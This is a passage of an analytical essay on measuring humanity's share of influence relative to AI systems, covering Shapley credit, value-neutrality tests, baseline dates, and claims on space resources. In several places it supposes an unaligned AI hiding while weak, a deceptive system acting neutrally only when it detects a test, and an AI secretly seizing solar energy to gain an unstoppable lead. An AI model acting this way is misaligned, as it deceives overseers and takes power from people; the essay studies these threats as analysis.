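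The Shapley value does give shares that add up to the total. It generalizes the Shapley–Shubik index from votes to any outcome. Each party's share is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. When either party can open the gate alone, whoever joins first adds everything, and when the gate needs both, whoever joins second does. Each party joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a half in both cases.

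The method also works with probabilities. Suppose the chance of ending a disease depends on who works on it.

| Who works on it | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% |
| People only | 20% |
| AI only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

People raise the chance by 10 percentage points if they join first and 40 if they join second, for an average of 25. AI raises it by 40 points if it joins first and 70 if it joins second, for an average of 55. The averages add up to 80 points, the total increase from people and AI together, so people's share is 31%. Dahl's subtraction would credit each with what it adds when joining second, giving people 40 points and AI 70, or 110 in all.

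These totals depend on strong assumptions. Someone has to know what each party could achieve alone, though people may soon have little recent experience of working without AI. The method treats every order of joining as equally likely, even if one party always moves first. It also needs a fixed list of parties, and the gate's rules don't determine which list is right. Suppose the gate opens only when every party presses its button. If humanity and the AI are one party each, humanity gets 50%. If humanity is ten people with a button each and the AI is still one party, the people together get 10/11, or 91%. If the AI is ten copies with a button each and humanity is one party, humanity gets 9%.

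A more serious objection is that the Shapley value gives people half the credit for each gate, whether or not they have a veto. Someone who fears what is behind the gate would much prefer the kind that needs both buttons, because people could then keep it shut. If either button opens the gate, the AI could open it over their objections.

### Protecting shares without measuring them

If nobody can calculate people's share of control, it may still be possible to check that a new AI method would not change how control is divided. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed such a test in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), a forerunner of the bit-counting test in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. For each goal *U* that people might have, it compares what the method would achieve in the service of *U* with what would happen if it did nothing:

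spread = the standard deviation, over all the goals, of [value for *U* with the method − value for *U* without it]

Turner and colleagues had developed a similar formula to penalise AI systems for side effects, but it averages the changes across goals, whereas Hubinger's formula measures how much they differ from goal to goal. A method is value-neutral if these differences are small. If everyone has access to such a method, nobody's goals gain an advantage over anyone else's.

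For instance, people might have $50 invested in making profits and $50 in improving schools. A method that doubles what each fund can achieve leaves the split at 50:50. A method that triples what the first can achieve but adds only a tenth to the second leaves schools with 27% of the total ($55 out of $205), even though it helps both. Hubinger worries about the second kind of method, since current training methods work best for goals that are easy to measure. The test would also cover an unaligned AI with 1% of resources. If the AI used the same neutral method as everyone else, its share would stay at 1%.

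The formula preserves unequal shares only if it measures gains in proportion to what each side started with. If one goal begins with $90 and another with $10, and both gain $10, the spread in gains is zero but the larger share falls from 90% to 83%. Hubinger requires values to be in comparable units but doesn't specify which units.

Commenters also objected that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible. No method can advance them, so including them would produce a large spread for any method that was good at anything. They added that a deceptive system might behave neutrally only when it detects a test. Hubinger replied that the test is meant to examine the algorithm inside the system, not its answers, but he conceded that a system that plans ahead could still cheat. Nobody can yet read the algorithm of a large AI system well enough to apply the test, so for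 now it is more useful as a statement of what developers should aim for.

### Getting what one wants without steering

Measuring influence by control has the awkward consequence that people can get almost everything they want from AI and still have no influence. Suppose AI systems run a city so competently that residents get 95% of what they want, although no vote, complaint or purchase of theirs would change anything. In Barry's terms, their success is very high but is all due to luck, because nothing they do affects the outcomes.

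Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them, which excludes these residents. Under this definition, people can keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without controlling AI directly, if they can still change their goals, notice when things go wrong and respond effectively. They can also lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a resident who never chooses the bus routes has lost little control if they can vote out whoever does.

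A harder case is a city where AI systems track what residents want and adjust everything before anyone asks. If residents came to prefer parks to car parks, parks would appear. Goldman's account ties power to action, so these residents have no power. But the outcome matches whichever option they prefer, which is much of what people want from power. Christiano's rule would credit the systems' resources to people, since the systems are aligned. The difference between the two accounts would matter only if the systems stopped tracking residents' wishes, because residents would then have no way to make them start again. This is a good reason to prefer Goldman's account for someone who wants a share of influence to work as insurance against such a failure.

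Choosing among these definitions is partly a political decision. *Power and Luck* (2012) argues this about a narrow definition of power from rational choice theory, which models people as pursuing their preferences efficiently. The definition's supporters present it as a neutral tool, but according to the essay, it closes off questions that people have good reason to ask. Someone who classes the residents' comfort as luck and looks no further can easily overlook who arranged the city so that the residents would never need to act.

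Every measure in this family also depends on what people assume would happen otherwise. For example, an AI system might need a supervisor's signature before it can approve a loan. Her signature decides the outcome if the loan would not go ahead without it, but makes no difference if the bank would replace her with someone who will sign. Both comparisons are accurate, but they measure different things.

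The choice of comparison is harder for humanity as a whole. Suppose people's efforts give them an 80% chance of a future they want, and they would have a 75% chance if they worked a little less hard and a 30% chance if they gave up altogether. Their influence is 5 percentage points compared with working less hard, or 50 compared with giving up. A comparison with a world in which people had never existed would credit humanity with everything AI systems do, since people built them. That includes whatever the systems do after people can no longer stop them.

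## Choosing the date of the baseline

Measures of control compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. To find out whether people have kept their share of influence, whatever unit we measure it in, we also have to compare their share now with their share on an earlier date. There are five main candidates for that date.

### Five candidate dates

In a hypothetical history, people start with effective control of everything, and AI systems slowly gain more of that control. By the time someone measures the human share, it is 63%.

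| Baseline date | Human share then | Part of that share people still have |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI system held resources | 100% | 63% |
| Today | 99% | 64% |
| When an unaligned AI first holds something | 90% | 70% |
| When AI can do all human work | 72% | 88% |
| One year before the check | 63.6% | 99% |

Whoever checks could truthfully report that people have lost more than a third of their share, or only 1% of it.

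*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses the earliest date. It starts humanity with 100% of the power and examines how people could end up with none. They would first have to give some away by mistake, like an investor who puts money into a Ponzi scheme and can't get it back. With a baseline of 100%, this first mistake counts as a loss. If people lose half their power and keep the rest, they can achieve only half of what the future could offer, although the essay does not class this as an existential catastrophe.

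A comment by Christiano, quoted in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, supports the same date. He describes humans as "previously the sole superpower" and AI as a new competitor. AI systems could grow rich from agency rents, the extra reward an agent can get because its employer cannot fully check its work. People would probably still be wealthier than before, much as a rising China makes Americans better off. But they would have a smaller share of influence over the future, which would matter most if humans and AI came into conflict.

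Someone deciding what to do next may prefer today's share as the baseline, since nobody can prevent losses that have already happened. However, "the share people have now" meant something different in 2019 than it does in 2026, so a goal worded that way needs to specify a year.

A baseline set when an unaligned AI first holds something, as in Christiano's 99% example, excludes that first loss. People might not notice when this date arrived, because an AI whose opponents held 99% of all resources would have good reason to hide.

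Its first holding might also be much larger than 1%. According to *Rogue AI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, investors who foresee the value of general AI will bid up the price of chips and researchers until a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. The market for such models would then be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and a model that escaped would take very valuable intellectual property with it. If that market were worth 20% of all wealth, the AI might start with several per cent, but probably not the full 20%, because it would have no customers at first and competition with the original would lower the price of both. The same AI might start with almost no share if influence were measured by the chips it controlled.

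The last fixed date is the arrival of AI that can do all human work. Market wealth describes people's position better after that date because the skills it leaves out matter less. In Maresca's model, it also determines who gets the AI labour. But a baseline set at that date leaves out every earlier loss, and in the table people had already lost 28% of the total by then.

### A date that moves every year

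The baseline can also move forward, so that each check compares people's share with the previous year's. Suppose people lose 1% of their remaining share every year. Every check finds that they have kept 99% of it. After *t* years, though, the fraction left is

0.99ᵗ

which is 90% after ten years, 74% after thirty and 37% after a hundred.

Multiplying the hundred yearly results together gives the same 37%, so yearly checks lose no information if someone keeps all the results. But people can miss the total decline if they treat each new figure as normal and forget the old ones. Measurement error can also hide small losses. If each estimate could be wrong by two percentage points, nobody could confirm a 1% loss in a single year, but the loss over a decade would be clear.

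In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of researchers takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the standard and so misses the earlier decline. Lawmakers can make the same mistake by requiring stocks to recover to their level of twenty years ago, when they were already depleted.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes fishing at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among older fishermen who used beach seines, nets that they haul in from the shore, 73% recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. Some fish that people had once ignored or used only as bait had become the main catch.

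*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Of 77 results, 13 were unclear. In 55 of the other 64, older people had higher baselines, meaning they remembered or expected a healthier environment or perceived more change. The same was true in 22 of 23 results on the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish.

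This is good evidence that the effect is common, but it does not show how large it usually is. The studies were too varied to combine, so Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result and ignored its size and statistical significance. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest did, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference between ages. Fisheries researchers may also not have published studies that found no effect.

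These studies are about nature, and influence might be different. Still, someone who has never known a pension fund run by people would have little reason to see an AI-run fund as a loss.

### How a fixed date can create a surplus

A fixed date stops the standard from drifting, but it can also preserve circumstances that happened to hold on that date. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions over 2008–2012 by an average of about 5% from a base year, usually 1990. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level. Their emissions had fallen sharply when the Soviet economy collapsed, so they received more emission permits than they were likely to need and could sell the surplus, which critics called "hot air".

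Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, estimated the surplus under six scenarios. In the central one, the two countries would have a surplus of over 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon across the five years, worth $22–170 billion depending on the price of permits. With rapid growth based on coal, they would have only 12 million tonnes.

Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania chose even more favourable base years, before 1990, when their emissions were 15–17% higher. This turned Eastern Europe's collective target from a 7% cut into a 3.3% increase on 1990. Poland promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1988 level, but by 1997 they were already about 20% below it, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, an article in the campaigners' newsletter ECO. ECO objected that the economic collapse of the 1990s "cannot lead to inherited rights".

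Later official data showed how much the base year mattered. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the 36 countries that took part had cut their emissions by 24%, against a target of 4%. But former communist countries had made cuts worth 18.5% of the group's base-year emissions before anyone signed the treaty. The target would have needed to be 22.5% to offset those earlier cuts. If the United States and Canada had also taken part, the whole group would have met its target on the day of signing.

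Negotiators knew about the surplus in 1997, and it may have helped the treaty take effect. After the United States withdrew, that could not happen without Russia. Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to leave once their surplus ran out, which suggests that they might not have joined without it.

A badly timed baseline could create the same kind of slack in humanity's share. Suppose a jump in chip prices cuts the human share of wealth from 90% to 80%, and an agreement signed that year makes 80% the baseline. Once chip prices fall back and the human share returns to 90%, people could lose a ninth of their share and still meet the baseline.

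### Shares held and shares expected

A baseline can record the share of influence people held on a date or the share they could then expect to end up with. A guaranteed 90% share has the same expected value as a nine-in-ten chance of 100%. People with the guaranteed share have already lost a tenth but will lose no more, while people with the gamble have lost nothing so far but have a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. Someone who needs only modest resources should prefer the guaranteed 90%, but someone who cannot bear AI controlling anything might prefer the gamble.

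Held and expected shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose people hold 100% of influence but have a 10% chance of losing it all. Ten years later, AI systems hold 5% and the danger has passed. People's held share has fallen from 100% to 95%, but their expected share has risen from 90% to 95%.

An expected share has to include dangers that already exist on the baseline date. Suppose a company is training an AI that has a 30% chance of being unaligned and, if unaligned, a 50% chance of taking everything before anyone stops it. The AI owns nothing yet, so people hold 100%, but the 15% chance of losing everything lowers their expected share to 85%.

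However, if the baseline allowed for every future danger, the goal of keeping humanity's share would be meaningless. A complete forecast of people's eventual share already includes losses to AI systems that nobody has started to build. If the forecast is accurate, the eventual share will equal it on average. So if the forecast is 40%, people will on average "keep" their 40% even though they lose most of the influence they hold now.

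A better rule is to include risks whose causes exist on the baseline date and leave out those that depend on someone creating a new danger later. The expected share should account for the risk from the AI already in training, even if its developers don't know it is unaligned. If a second company decides the next year to train an unaligned AI, the added risk counts as a new loss. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the 85% also depends on whether the first company will stop in time. If investigators later discover that the first AI was unaligned all along, they should correct the baseline from 85% to 50%, as they would any other error in the records.

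Even with this rule, an expected share sets a low standard if the baseline date was already dangerous. Using 85% as the standard means accepting a 15% chance of losing everything. Christiano's argument avoids this problem by comparing what people hold at the start with what they can expect at the end, so a danger that already existed at the start would show up as a gap between the two.

### Reasons for an earlier or a later date

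An early date is better for judging how well people have handled AI, because it covers every loss they could have prevented. A later date is more useful for planning. In the hedge-fund comparison, a manager who measured her success against the original million would appear to fail even if she did everything right after the first loss.

Consent can also be a reason for a later date. If people knowingly let AI systems keep some of what they earn, it seems odd to count those earnings as a human loss forever. But agreement alone isn't enough, since the investor in the Ponzi scheme also agreed to hand over the money. Acceptance should carry more weight if people understood what they were giving up and could have taken it back, and less if they have never known anything else, like the beginners at Arraial do Cabo.

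Recent dates usually have better records. But a baseline set before AI systems could hold anything requires no survey, because people then held 100% of everything that had an owner. For any later date, a count by effective control requires evidence of who could overrule whom, which investigators may be unable to reconstruct years afterwards.

Kyoto's rules on forests show how much poor records can matter. Estimates for Russian forests around 1990 ranged from absorbing 184 million tonnes of carbon a year to releasing 69 million. Victor and colleagues point out that over five years this uncertainty is about as large as their highest estimate of the Russian and Ukrainian surplus. They suggest limiting trade to emissions that can be measured reliably. Land use also changed some countries' baselines considerably. Australia raised its baseline by 31.6% by including its 1990 emissions from land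 use and forestry, according to Morel and Shishlov.

### Whether any date is neutral

Shares add up to 100%, so a date that gives people a higher baseline gives AI systems a lower one. An early date benefits anyone whose share has been falling and disadvantages anyone whose share has been rising.

Averaging over several years would reduce the effect of one unusual year, such as the year of high chip prices, but someone would still have to choose the years. Ecologists have the same difficulty with coral reefs. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* points out that reefs have changed over time with or without people, so choosing a baseline involves judging which state is normal or desirable.

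Fixing a future date before anyone knows who will be ahead would stop negotiators from choosing a date because it favors one side. The Kyoto negotiators chose 1990 when they already knew whose emissions had fallen since. But a date known in advance gives everyone a reason to acquire as much as they can before it arrives, and an AI that needs to consume very little may be better at this than people are.

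Repeatedly resetting the baseline creates a different incentive, because a party that expects to lose its unused holdings at the next reset has little reason to save them. Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to sell their surplus permits instead of saving them, because negotiators planned to set new targets every five years and would probably take away any permits left over.

The earliest date favours humanity most, because it sets humanity's share at 100%, the maximum. Someone who believes that AI systems can have no claims of their own may accept that bias. But if AI systems might have such claims, choosing this date requires a better argument than that people were there first, because ECO's objection to inherited rights would then apply to people as well.

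## Outer space and other unclaimed resources

Nearly everything within reach had no owner, whatever baseline date people choose. Whether a count of humanity's share includes these unclaimed resources can change the result by a factor of a billion.

### How much lies within reach

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Milky Way contains a few hundred billion other stars, and there are billions of other galaxies.

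In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far from Earth human actions could ever have an effect. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent from Earth today will never reach the more distant galaxies. The affectable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could eventually reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, and it contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total. These are fewer than 5% of the galaxies people can observe. An equal division would give everyone alive today at least 100 billion stars.

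These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density as space expands. Most cosmologists accept this, but Ord warns that it is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the limit might not exist.

Because the region's volume depends on the cube of the distance, spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter as ones travelling close to the speed of light. The total therefore depends on an assumption about how fast future spacecraft could travel.

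A traveller can make a round trip only within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region of about 2 billion galaxies. People on Earth could send a probe further, but they would never learn what it did. If shares are measured by effective control, people who stayed on Earth could hold at most about a tenth of the affectable galaxies. Only those who made the journey could control the rest, and they might be AI systems.

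### What it would take to spread

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the resources needed to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machinery uses the power to mine the planet, turns half the material into solar collectors and puts them in orbit around the Sun. The new collectors beam back power for more mining. Each batch takes five years to make and place, but the growth compounds, so the whole planet is dismantled after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

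The collectors then power a launcher, such as a very long magnetic gun. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram replicator that can copy itself using material from an asteroid.

| Type of rocket | Mass of each probe | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time needed, using the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
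| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The times allow for collectors that convert a third of the sunlight and a launcher that wastes half the power. They also include launching spare probes, up to 40 per galaxy, because a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a fast one. Even the fastest probes reach far fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion, partly because they coast and lose speed as space expands, and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg assume there are fewer galaxies.

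Nobody can currently build such a replicator, but it may be possible because nature already has some. An acorn weighing a gram, for example, can build an oak tree. The estimate is very sensitive to the replicator's mass. If it weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the fusion launch would need the Sun's whole output for 11,400 years. That is still short compared with the billions of years the journeys would take.

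The Sun's energy makes the project feasible. Powering the fusion launch with the light replicators would take more than four billion years at the world's present rate of energy supply, but 25 days for someone who held 1% of the Sun's output.

### Whether a delay costs anything

Flexible influence is useful because people can decide later what to do with it, and Christiano claims that a delay of decades hardly changes what they can reach. Ord's figures support this claim. The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. Waiting 50 years would put about 150 galaxies out of 20 billion out of reach. The loss would be about 0.02% after a million years and 2% after 100 million, and would become severe only after about a billion years, when it would reach 20%. In 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together,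 would still be within reach.

Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion.

This reasoning covers what people lose to the expansion of space, but they could also lose galaxies to a rival. If an unaligned AI launches probes from the solar system 30 years before people do, and both sides' probes travel at the same speed, the AI's probes will arrive first everywhere. Faster probes could make up for the delay. Probes that left 30 years late at 99% of light speed would overtake probes travelling at 80% after 125 light years, a tiny fraction of the Milky Way's width. So Christiano's claim is right about what remains reachable, but whether people would find it already occupied depends on how fast each side can travel and whether a latecomer could take anything from the first arrival.

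### Four ways to count what nobody owns

A count can treat unclaimed resources in four ways. The claimed-only rule leaves them out until somebody claims them. The common-property rule treats them as belonging to all of humanity. The proportional rule divides them in proportion to what each side held at the baseline date, and the first-reach rule credits them to whoever could reach them first.

Suppose people hold 99% of Earth and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The AI then claims half of the solar system, while people claim nothing beyond Earth. We can compare these holdings by measuring them in sunlight. If the sunlight that reaches Earth stands for everything on Earth and counts as 1, the Sun's whole output is 2.2 billion. The AI's holdings grow from 0.01 to about 1.1 billion, while people's stay at 0.99.

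| Rule | Human share before the AI's claim | Human share after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed-only | 99% | Less than one billionth |
| Common-property | Almost 100% | 50% |
| Proportional | 99% | 49.5% |
| First-reach, if the AI is ahead | Less than one billionth | Less than one billionth |

Under the claimed-only rule, the human share stays at 99% until the day of the claim, then falls to almost nothing, although nobody has taken anything from people. Most statistics on wealth and energy use this rule, and it requires no forecast or theory of who deserves what, but it gives no warning of such a fall.

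Under the common-property rule, the AI's claim halves the human share, because the rule credits people with the whole solar system beforehand. A count by legal title that treated the claim as void would leave people with almost 100%. But people can't use most of what the common-property rule credits to them. If the AI had seized all of Earth and left space alone, people would have had nowhere to live, yet their share under the rule would still have been above 99.9999999%.

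The proportional rule is closest to Christiano's reasoning, in which people with 99% of today's resources hope for 99% of the universe. It only works if the proportions are fixed at the baseline date. If each new count used the latest holdings, the AI's claim would also entitle it to nearly all of the remaining half. The human share would then always equal the share under the claimed-only rule, because dividing the unclaimed resources in the same ratio as the claimed ones leaves the overall ratio unchanged.

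Under the first-reach rule, the AI's claim doesn't change humanity's share, because people had already lost the solar system when the AI became able to get there before them. If people had been able to get there first but preferred to wait, the rule would have given them almost 100% before the claim. This rule gives the earliest warning of the four, but it requires someone to judge which side would arrive first when neither has set out.

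The results also depend on how much of space is counted. Ord estimates that the galaxies in the affectable universe together emit about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun. If they were all counted under the common-property rule, the AI's claim to half the solar system would reduce the human share by less than one part in 10²⁰. Yet whoever held half the Sun could, within a day, launch probes toward every reachable galaxy. The human share can therefore barely change even when an event decides who gets most of the resources counted.

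### A small share of a very large amount

If people went from holding 99% of Earth's resources to holding 1% of the solar system's, they would lose nearly all of their share but become far richer. One per cent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Divided among eight billion people, it would give each of them 25 times as much power as the whole world uses now.

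Whether that is a good deal depends on what people value. The same arithmetic applies to the AI. If people kept 99% of the solar system, an AI with the other 1% would still have 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The amount people hold also does not measure how safe they are. If the AI held 99% of the Sun's output and people held the rest, it would have 99 times as much power as they did to use in any conflict, however rich they were. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owned a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would control the future, because Earth's whole economy could not compete with them. On this view, economic strength on Earth matters mainly because it helps its holder build the swarm first or stop others from building it.

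### Turning a brief lead into a lasting one

The philosopher William MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could use it to grab resources in the solar system and gain "permanent material superiority". With a billion times as much energy as Earth receives, it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. An AI system acting for itself could do the same.

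Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury illustrates how quickly a lead could grow. The area of the collectors grows from one square kilometre to enough to surround the Sun in 31 years, an average of about 3.4-fold a year. A rival that started the same process five years later would typically have about 1/460 as much power as the leader. Once the leader's collectors surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, a rival further out would get no sunlight, and the leader would no longer need better technology to stay ahead.

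Rivals might be able to prevent this, because under the same plan the leader would spend most of the 31 years running a small and highly visible mining operation on a planet that others could also reach. Any that noticed would have years to join in, negotiate or attack. MacAskill's warning is strongest if AI greatly shortens this period, or if nobody thinks the early stages are worth opposing. He suspects governments do not seriously discuss the problem because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

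He would like to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. Countries could ban some uses of space resources, require international approval for them, or agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to new laws that requires international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. Such a clause might meet little resistance now because nobody has plans it would obstruct. However, if an unaligned AI ignored the limits, they would hold back only its competitors.

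### What the law says about claims in space

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation". A state cannot acquire territory there by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. More than 110 states have joined the treaty, including every major space power.

The treaty is less clear about companies. A company probably could not own a piece of the Moon, because states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and a state would have to recognise the company's title. But lawyers disagree about whether it could own what it dug up. One question MacAskill says experts should settle while private uses are still small is which of them would break the treaty.

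A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, but disclaims national sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The comparison seems reasonable for a tank of lunar ice but works badly for an entire planet. If a company turned all of Mercury into solar collectors, it would own everything it had extracted, and no planet would remain for the ban on appropriation to protect.

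The American law also treats companies organised in the United States as citizens, so a company run by AI systems could own what it mined. A measure based on legal title would attribute all of those resources to people.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes the opposite approach. It treats as the common heritage of mankind the Moon, the rest of the solar system apart from Earth, and their natural resources. It does not cover other stars. Its members agree to set up an international system to govern extraction when extraction is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly. This is close to the common-property rule, although a fair division need not be equal. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

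The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, support the American position. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation and agree to announce safety zones around their operations to avoid interference. The accords are not legally binding, but more than 60 states have signed them, according to WAM's *الإمارات تقود فريق الخبراء الدولي المعني بالوعي بالحالة الفضائية* (2026). At a workshop in Abu Dhabi in 2025, signatories rehearsed how to handle competition for resources and missions that come too close to each other. Safety zones could come to resemble property if they last long enough and cover the best sites.

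Much of the current negotiation takes place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 members and decides by consensus. A working group of its legal subcommittee is due to finish recommended principles on space resources in 2027. WAM's *UAE reinforces its global presence to advance space sustainability* (2026) reports that the full committee met in Vienna from 10 to 19 June 2026 and that the Emirati delegation concentrated on sharing data to prevent collisions in orbit. Collisions are a much more immediate problem than the question of who may dismantle a planet, which may be why they get more attention.

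In the position paper reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026), the Chinese government calls outer space "the shared domain of all humanity" and says international law increasingly lags behind what countries do there. The European Union has called space a "global commons", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. Such language favours the common-property rule, but it does not entitle anyone to a definite amount, because everyone can have a right to use a commons even if one user takes nearly all of it.

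The law of the sea offers a more exact model. Under the 1982 UN convention, an applicant for a permit to mine metal nodules from the international seabed generally has to propose an area large enough for two mines of similar value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses one site and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining. A similar rule for the solar system would have required the AI in the example to divide whatever it wanted in two and let people choose a half. If someone could enforce the rule, the human share of space could not fall below 50% merely because the AI got there first.

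### When a first claim is fair

Philosophers have asked for centuries how anyone can come to own something that belonged to nobody. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people own their labour and acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them, provided that "enough, and as good" is left for others. Someone who drinks from a river, for example, harms nobody because the rest of the river is still there.

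The AI's claim to half the solar system might meet this condition, since it leaves people with 1.1 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the affectable universe is finite, so if a series of claimants each take half of what remains, they must eventually leave too little. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if the last claim is unfair because nothing is left, the claim before it was also unfair, because it left the next person unable to claim anything. The same reasoning applies to each earlier claim, back to the first.

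Nozick therefore proposed a weaker test, under which a claim is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had remained free for anyone to use. Someone may fence off land that nobody depends on, but they may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. He also doubted that labour determines how much a person acquires, and asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

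The AI's claim would probably pass Nozick's test for fairness, because people were not using that half of the solar system and are no worse off without it. The claim would fail if the AI used its new power to dominate people, or if its collectors blocked the sunlight on its way to Earth. The AI could let that sunlight through by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick's comparison is too narrow. Nozick considers only how people would have fared if the resource had stayed unowned, and not how they would have fared if they had claimed it themselves or shared it. If people had planned to settle the solar system twenty years later, the AI's claim would deprive them of a great deal. Judged against those alternatives, many first claims would be unfair, including many that people have made against one another.

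A claim can therefore pass Nozick's test and still reduce the human share from 99% to less than a billionth, as measured by the claimed-only rule. Protecting that share requires a stricter principle, such as a right to an equal or proportional part of the resources that nobody made.

Locke's theory also raises the question of whose labour counts. He wrote that the turf his servant had cut and the grass his horse had bitten became his property. If an AI system is like the horse, everything it claims belongs to its owner, and half the solar system is human property even if the AI refuses to hand any of it over. If it is more like an independent settler, it owns what it claims. Someone who thinks AI systems can never own anything has to rely on the comparison with the horse, which fits an obedient AI much better than an unaligned one.

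### Other civilisations

All of these totals assume that nobody else is competing for the same galaxies. According to Ord, an alien civilisation within 33 billion light years of Earth that began expanding now could reach some of the places that people could reach. That distance is twice the radius of the affectable universe, so the region has eight times the volume and contains about 160 billion galaxies.

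Suppose aliens got to half of the affectable universe first. If people and the AI divided the remaining 10 billion galaxies 99 to 1, people would have 9.9 billion instead of 19.8 billion. They would have 99% of what was available to anyone from Earth, but only 49.5% of the affectable universe. By the common-property rule, people would have lost half of their holdings to aliens. This is a reason to subtract what aliens are likely to take before counting the rest as humanity's.

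Nobody knows how much to subtract. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. People have seen no sign of such visitors, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. But this is evidence only about civilisations close enough and old enough to have arrived already.

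Looking further away is of limited help, because a fast civilisation travels only slightly behind the light that would reveal it. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when astronomers could first detect it. One expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible. A civilisation could also hide by delaying large construction in each galaxy until the light from that construction would arrive too late to give a useful warning.

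However, distant rivals would only slightly increase what people lose through a short delay. If people and aliens expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, and people set out 30 years late, the two sides meet about 15 light years closer to Earth. That loss is negligible in a region billions of light years across.

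## When the measures disagree about whether humanity kept its share

A single claim in space can cut humanity's share to almost nothing by one way of counting and leave it unchanged by another. Switching units can have the same effect. Four hypothetical futures show where this happens.

In the robot economy, AI does all the work. People own every machine and can redirect or switch off any of them.

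In the economy of the thrifty AIs, the law lets AI systems own property, and they save more than people do. They started with 1% of all wealth. After 48 years they own almost half of everything that has a price, including the chips and power plants. People still do all the paid work, which earns them 60% of total income, and only people can vote.

In the "head start in space" scenario, an unaligned AI with only $500 million, about a millionth of the world's wealth, secretly spent it on solar collectors near the Sun that build more collectors. Nobody can now catch up with the AI or stop it.

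In the rubber-stamp world, people own everything, hold every office and earn the same wages as before. AI systems prepare every major decision, and people sign without reading.

The table shows whether people kept the share they have today. It counts property toward its owner's share and treats the $500 million as the AI's own.

| Measure | Robot economy | Thrifty AIs | Head start in space | Rubber-stamp world |
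|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market wealth | Kept | Lost (50%) | Kept | Kept |
| Labour share | Lost (0%) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Human share of income | Kept | Lost (80%) | Kept | Kept |
| Computing power | Kept | Lost (50%) | Kept | Kept |
| Energy in use | Kept | Lost (50%) | Kept at first | Kept |
| Energy in space, by who could reach it first | Kept | On the edge | Lost | Kept |
| Votes and offices | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
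| Control over outcomes | Kept | Partly lost | Lost in the long run | Disputed |

### Why the verdicts differ

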